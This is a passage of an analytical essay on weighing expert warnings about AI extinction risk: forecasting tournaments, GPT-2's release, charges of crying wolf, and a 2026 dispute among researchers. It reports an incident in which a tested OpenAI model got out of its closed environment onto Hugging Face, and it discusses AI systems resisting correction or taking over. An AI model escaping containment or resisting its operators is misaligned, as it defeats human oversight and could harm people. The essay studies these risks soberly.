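| The arguments each expert gives, and her answers to the other's | The layperson may not understand them, and a quick, fluent speaker can seem to win while being wrong. |
| How many other experts agree with each | They may have relied on one another or chosen the field because they already held that view. |
| What other experts think of each one's competence, including qualifications | A degree shows knowledge of a subject, but not skill at estimating unprecedented risks. Those who award it may share the same mistaken assumptions. |
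| Each expert's interests and biases | Both sides often have them, and a biased expert can still be right. |
| Each expert's record | It covers easier questions, such as what will happen next year. |

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, since a layperson who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one occurs. For an untestable risk, the layperson would have to rely more on the other four.

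Agreement among experts can be especially misleading. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. If ten such experts warn of it independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them just trust the tenth, it is only 2. Most real groups fall in between, because their members read the same papers but also check some of the claims themselves.

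People may also choose a field because of views they already hold. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 students fear a new technology before they know much about it, and 40% of them go on to study its dangers, compared with 2% of the other 900. The new field then has 40 worried members and 18 others, so 69% of its specialists were worried before they did any research. People who choose to build the technology may likewise have been unworried from the start. Because the share of worried experts in each group may reflect who joined it, a layperson can look for experts who changed their minds and ask what evidence persuaded them.

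### Why experts seldom say "I don't know"

The most accurate answer to a question about an unprecedented risk may be that nobody knows. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, use a mathematical model to explain why experts are reluctant to say so. In the model, some experts are competent and some aren't, and some questions are unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer to an answerable question and recognizes an unanswerable one. An incompetent expert learns no answers and can't tell which questions are answerable. All of them want the client to think they are competent.

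Suppose half of the experts are competent, half of the questions are answerable, and every answer is either yes or no, with equal probability. If everyone were honest, the incompetent experts would say "I don't know", and so would the competent ones who faced an unanswerable question. These two groups make up 50% and 25% of cases, so a client who heard "I don't know" would give the expert a one in three chance of being competent.

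An expert who doesn't know the answer can look more competent by guessing than by admitting it. Half the time she will be right, and the client will take her for a competent expert who knew the answer. If she is wrong, he can conclude only that she didn't know, so he will give her a one in three chance of being competent, the same as if she had admitted it. On average, he will give her a two in three chance if she guesses. Checking whether experts were right is therefore not enough to make them honest. When a risk can't be tested, the client can't check even that, so a confident guess is safer still.

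Backus and Little find that checking whether the question was answerable can help. A competent expert knows when a question can't be answered, so she can say "I don't know" and expect the check to support her. If the check shows that the question was unanswerable, anyone who answered it confidently has revealed that she couldn't tell. Clients usually need other experts to make this check, so Backus and Little suggest that experts on difficult questions should work under other experts. Before asking for the probability of an unprecedented disaster, a government could ask independent specialists which parts of the question anyone can answer.

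The model doesn't cover experts who care about more than their reputation, or what a government should do when an expert's honest answer is "I don't know". That answer is not a reassurance, because an expert who can't estimate a risk hasn't shown that it is small.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people to try to change one another's minds about the chances of various disasters. Williams and the institute report that 89 of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 80 were experts, most of them on particular risks. Participants worked in teams and wrote explanations of their forecasts. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay them for accuracy, so it offered money for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

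| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last row gives figures for AI experts, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote. Those experts also disagreed with each other, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

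Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

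The format may also have kept the two groups from agreeing. Participants complained afterwards about slow, anonymous written exchanges, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a response. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were not a random sample either, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously. The tournament is therefore good evidence that the two groups disagreed, but weaker evidence about what experts in general believe or whether a better debate could lead the groups to agree.

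By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

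Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But the participants who were most accurate in the short term were as worried about extinction as the others, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust. The experts forecast AI progress better, which is a reason to listen to them about how fast the technology will develop, but someone can be right about that and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

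Someone who trusts the two groups equally can average their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction, which gives about 1.7%. If they give the experts only a 20% chance of being right, the result is still 0.9%, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. These numbers can't settle whether to take a precaution that is justified only if the risk is at least 1%, because the answer depends on how far they trust each group. But if a precaution is justified at a risk of 0.1%, they can support it whichever group is right.

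## What do the warnings about AI show so far?

The tournament's estimates of human extinction cover the period to 2100, so nobody can score them for a long time. Some other warnings about AI are easier to check because they were about a specific harm that people have since looked for, or included a date that has already passed.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It was a forerunner of ChatGPT. AI researchers normally published such models in full, but OpenAI released only a smaller version, about a twelfth of the size of the full model.

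OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and send spam and phishing messages. It said of the decision to withhold the model, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". People often recall that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that an open letter in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, used to describe the media coverage.

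This warning named a hazard but gave no probability and no time frame, so nobody can score it. We can still ask whether the misuse happened. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI's staff found in the meantime by watching online forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they blamed on the press coverage, but no sign of anyone writing code to do it. They concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than they had thought, though they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

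Outside researchers showed that misuse was at least possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version scored 6.72. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

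OpenAI's caution probably did not prevent much. Before the company released the full model, students at Brown University had already published a similar one, and since November 2019 anyone has been able to download the original. People did later use language models for all four purposes OpenAI had listed, but mostly much better ones. Even then, OpenAI found that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

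Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, looked back on it in Clark (2024), *Import AI 375*. In a passage reprinted in Willison (2024), *GPT-2 five years later*, he writes that the risks people forecast from a good understanding of a technology will happen at some point, but he thinks people have "a poor record" of knowing when, on what scale and how severely. That fairly describes the warnings about GPT-2, and it is a serious admission, because a warning is of little use without a time frame.

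### GPT-2's critics, then and now

Many academics complained in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to get attention. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before researchers could study it, and had published a list of general risks instead of a proper assessment. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, was sure that people would use such models for disinformation, but didn't know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. He estimated that an organisation could build its own for about $100,000, so withholding it would hold up small research groups more than a hostile government. According to Willison, the cost had fallen to about $20 by 2024.

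OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. He said many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He feared that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a release.

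Brundage is right that the later lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. OpenAI could not take the model back after publishing it, and waiting nine months did fairly little harm, so even a modest risk could justify waiting. The EFF's complaint is harder to answer, because without a proper assessment nobody outside the company could tell whether the risk was modest or negligible.

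### The charge of crying wolf

In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a British campaign group, makes the charge at greater length. But several of his examples are failed promises rather than false alarms. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk once expected a man on Mars within ten. These are reasons to distrust technology executives' timing. Jones also cites a warning about extinction that AI company leaders signed in 2023, which gave no date.

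To show that someone has cried wolf about a catastrophe, a critic needs a warning that gave a date which has since passed. In early 2025 a writer who shares the fear of AI looked for such warnings. None of the several accusers the writer checked had cited a failed prediction. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter, and nobody supplied a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false.

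The search was not thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them the writer's own followers, and the writer admitted to setting a high bar for what counted. The writer also conceded some cases. In 2023 a think tank called The Future Society had proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. It set the threshold so low that the class included models already in public use. Somebody also accused the protest group StopAI of saying that all models above the same threshold risked causing extinction, and of later deleting the claim, but the writer could not verify this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, has repeatedly refused to give dates. That protects him from a failed prediction, but it also means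 that his warning can remain unresolved indefinitely.

The Future Society proposed regulation, which is different from predicting disaster. Lawmakers can require engineers to inspect every large dam without predicting that every large dam will fail. But a proposal is some evidence of how big its supporters think the risk is. Reporting safety tests costs a company little, so requiring it can make sense even when the risk is tiny. Deleting a working model costs it much more, so anyone who demands that must believe the danger is much greater. If such models then prove harmless for years, it is fair to ask what evidence the demand was based on.

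Clark has become more careful about this distinction. He now worries that governments seldom give up powers once they have them, and he has grown sceptical of proposals such as licences for AI developers. He still supports OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects, advice that was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

### Hinton's two forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has made one forecast that people can already check. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about the job.

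Hinton was mainly wrong about what would follow from better AI. A program may spot a tumour as well as a radiologist, but the radiologist also performs biopsies, advises surgeons and answers for the diagnosis. His advice was worse than his forecast, because a hospital that had followed it would now lack the specialists who began training in 2016. This is a reason to be careful when he reasons from what AI can do to what it will do to society, but a much weaker reason to doubt his understanding of the technology.

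In 2023 Hinton said that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, so it is too early to call the forecast false. It will already look poor if AI is still far from matching people in 2040, so the writer who searched for failed predictions was too lenient in thinking that nobody could fairly accuse Hinton of crying wolf before 2043. If AI does surpass people in that period, Hinton will have been right about its abilities, but that is not in itself a catastrophe.

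### A scenario with a date in its title

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasters thought 2027 was the year in which AI was most likely to reach roughly human level. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons three years later, in mid-2030. Readers can easily mistake the year in the title for the date of the deaths. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long reply to such fears, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) pointed out in November that 2027 was only about six weeks away.

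As Pinker acknowledges, they also thought it would probably take somewhat longer. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think there was a 60% chance that the event would come later. If 2027 ends without such an AI, that will count against the scenario, but much less than its title suggests.

### How forecasts of AI progress have done

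Forecasts of how quickly AI would improve provide a better record to examine. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most, includes his own mistakes.

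| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
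| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

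These errors are correlated. Todd explains that AI began improving faster in 2024, and forecasters had to guess whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who guessed wrong was likely to be wrong about mathematics, programming and long tasks together. The results are therefore strong evidence that people underestimated this trend, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next one.

They also don't confirm the warnings of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if AI becomes far more capable than people, people fail to control it, and it then kills everyone. A worried expert puts the probabilities of these steps at 80%, 50% and 50%, and a sceptic puts them at 20%, 10% and 10%, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

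Worried expert: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

Sceptic: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%

If the very capable AI arrives, the expert's estimate rises to 25% and the sceptic's to 1%. The sceptic was too confident about the first step and has to multiply his estimate by five. He may also decide to trust his own judgement less. But they still disagree by a factor of 25, because nothing has yet tested the other two steps.

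Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is mildly reassuring, since a catastrophe would also be an effect. But effects can arrive long after the abilities that cause them.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said they were racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself, and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

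Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

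Coxon's sentence is mainly about what other people believe, so it can be true even if AI is harmless. Hubinger's reply is some evidence for it. Hubinger's sentence is a claim about the risk itself, and it gives a probability for the period ending in September 2036.

Marcus replied to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that people at the companies mean what they say, but he doubted that they know much about the world beyond their technical work, including how wars are fought. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it could kill every human being, and he had never seen anyone do so convincingly. This is a good objection to forecasts of extinction but a weaker one to precautions, since an AI system that killed a tenth of humanity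 would be terrible enough to justify them.

The science writer Philip Ball also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. In Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he complains that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air" and that journalists did not ask where it came from. They should have asked. The dam engineer could show the owner four steps that multiply to 10%, and the owner could dispute any of them. A reader told only "more than 10%" has no steps to dispute, which is part of the case against using extinction probabilities at all.

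When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model being tested got out of its closed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball thinks this shows very little. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention, which implies that they were not. The incident is good evidence that a company can fail to contain a model and fail to notice, which is part of the second step, though it is poor evidence that AI would kill anyone.

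### "90 percent right"

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) puts warnings about AI in a long line of failed prophecies. He recalls that a British prime minister said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more "cagey", because if people are still here in ten years, those who gave extinction a 10% chance can announce that they were "90 percent right".

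If nobody has died by 2036, Hubinger's forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, slightly worse than that of a sceptic who said 0.1% (lower is better). Mueller is right that survival would hardly embarrass those who gave the warning, but it would also do little to vindicate him. A reader who now trusts Hubinger and that sceptic equally should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of being right.

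Mueller's history is also less comforting than he suggests. The next European war killed tens of millions of people. The warnings exaggerated its effects and were wrong about the chemical weapons many people feared, but they were not foolish. His list, like other lists of false alarms, includes only disasters that didn't happen. He approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If that explains why there was no nuclear war, the warnings may have helped people decide to restrain nuclear weapons.

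### Are the warnings advertising?

Jones calls such warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that makes a product sound powerful. People who make this argument may mean that the people giving the warnings are lying, or only that the warnings bring in money.

There is little evidence that Coxon and Hubinger are lying. Coxon gave up his job, though he also became famous. Hubinger told the public that his own employer had no plan for the most dangerous thing it might build, which seems unlikely to be marketing. Coxon also says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, they are playing down their fears rather than exaggerating them, but outsiders mostly have to take his word for this. Ball and Marcus, who have no wish to flatter the companies, both accept that many of these fears are real.

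There was more evidence in 2019 for the charge that the warning was advertising, because OpenAI gave journalists a demonstration before it gave researchers access. But OpenAI then published findings that made its own warning look weaker, which a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to publish.

Sincere warnings can still work as advertising. Marcus claims that whenever people say AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more". But investors may have a simpler reason to put money in, because by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026. Showing that warnings bring in extra investment would require comparing companies whose staff warn of disaster with similar companies whose staff don't, or finding that investors put in more after warnings than after new products.

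Jones also suspects that AI companies ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals. That may be true of particular laws, and their details would show it. But if both opposing and supporting regulation are taken as signs of bad motives, nothing a company does could count against the theory. Evidence that a company times its warnings to fund-raising, or that its staff mock them in private, would be much more convincing, though the danger could still be real.

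*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and the company went on building AI. Critics can take this as a sign that he isn't really afraid, but he may think that rivals would build it anyway, and less carefully. His conduct fits either explanation, so it is weak evidence about his sincerity. Either way, he owes the public an explanation of why the risk is worth taking.

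### What to look for before 2036

If humanity survives, both sides will say they expected that, so they need to agree on signs that would appear earlier.

| Who | Claim and date | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Their private messages from before his resignation express this fear | In those messages they dismiss it |
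| Hubinger | The risk of extinction by September 2036 is above 10% | Companies come close to superintelligence, and their systems resist correction in ordinary use | Progress stalls, or a method of control keeps working as the systems improve |
| Marcus | AI will not kill everyone by 2030 | AI becomes much more capable, and people still stop its misbehaviour easily | An AI system causes mass deaths and its operators struggle to shut it down |
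| Mueller | Fear of AI will prove as mistaken as earlier alarms, in about ten years | No disaster occurs, even where governments took few precautions | Serious harm occurs mainly where precautions were missing |

Ball gives no date, but Hubinger could answer him at any time by publishing the steps behind his number.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, recommends choosing such signs in advance. It suggests that governments rethink their plans if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or does more than half of AI research. Those are signs of capability, so they bear more on Hinton's forecast than on Hubinger's. Testing the danger requires signs that people are losing control.

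Suppose a reader thinks Hubinger and the sceptic are equally likely to be right. She thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 some AI system will seriously resist its operators outside a test if Hubinger is right, and a 10% chance if the sceptic is. Her confidence in Hubinger should rise from 50% to 86% if this happens and fall to 31% if it doesn't. She would learn far more from either result than from humanity surviving another ten years.

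In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. A bet on extinction would be no better, since Alexander couldn't collect if he won, but they could bet on whether an AI system will resist its operators by 2030.
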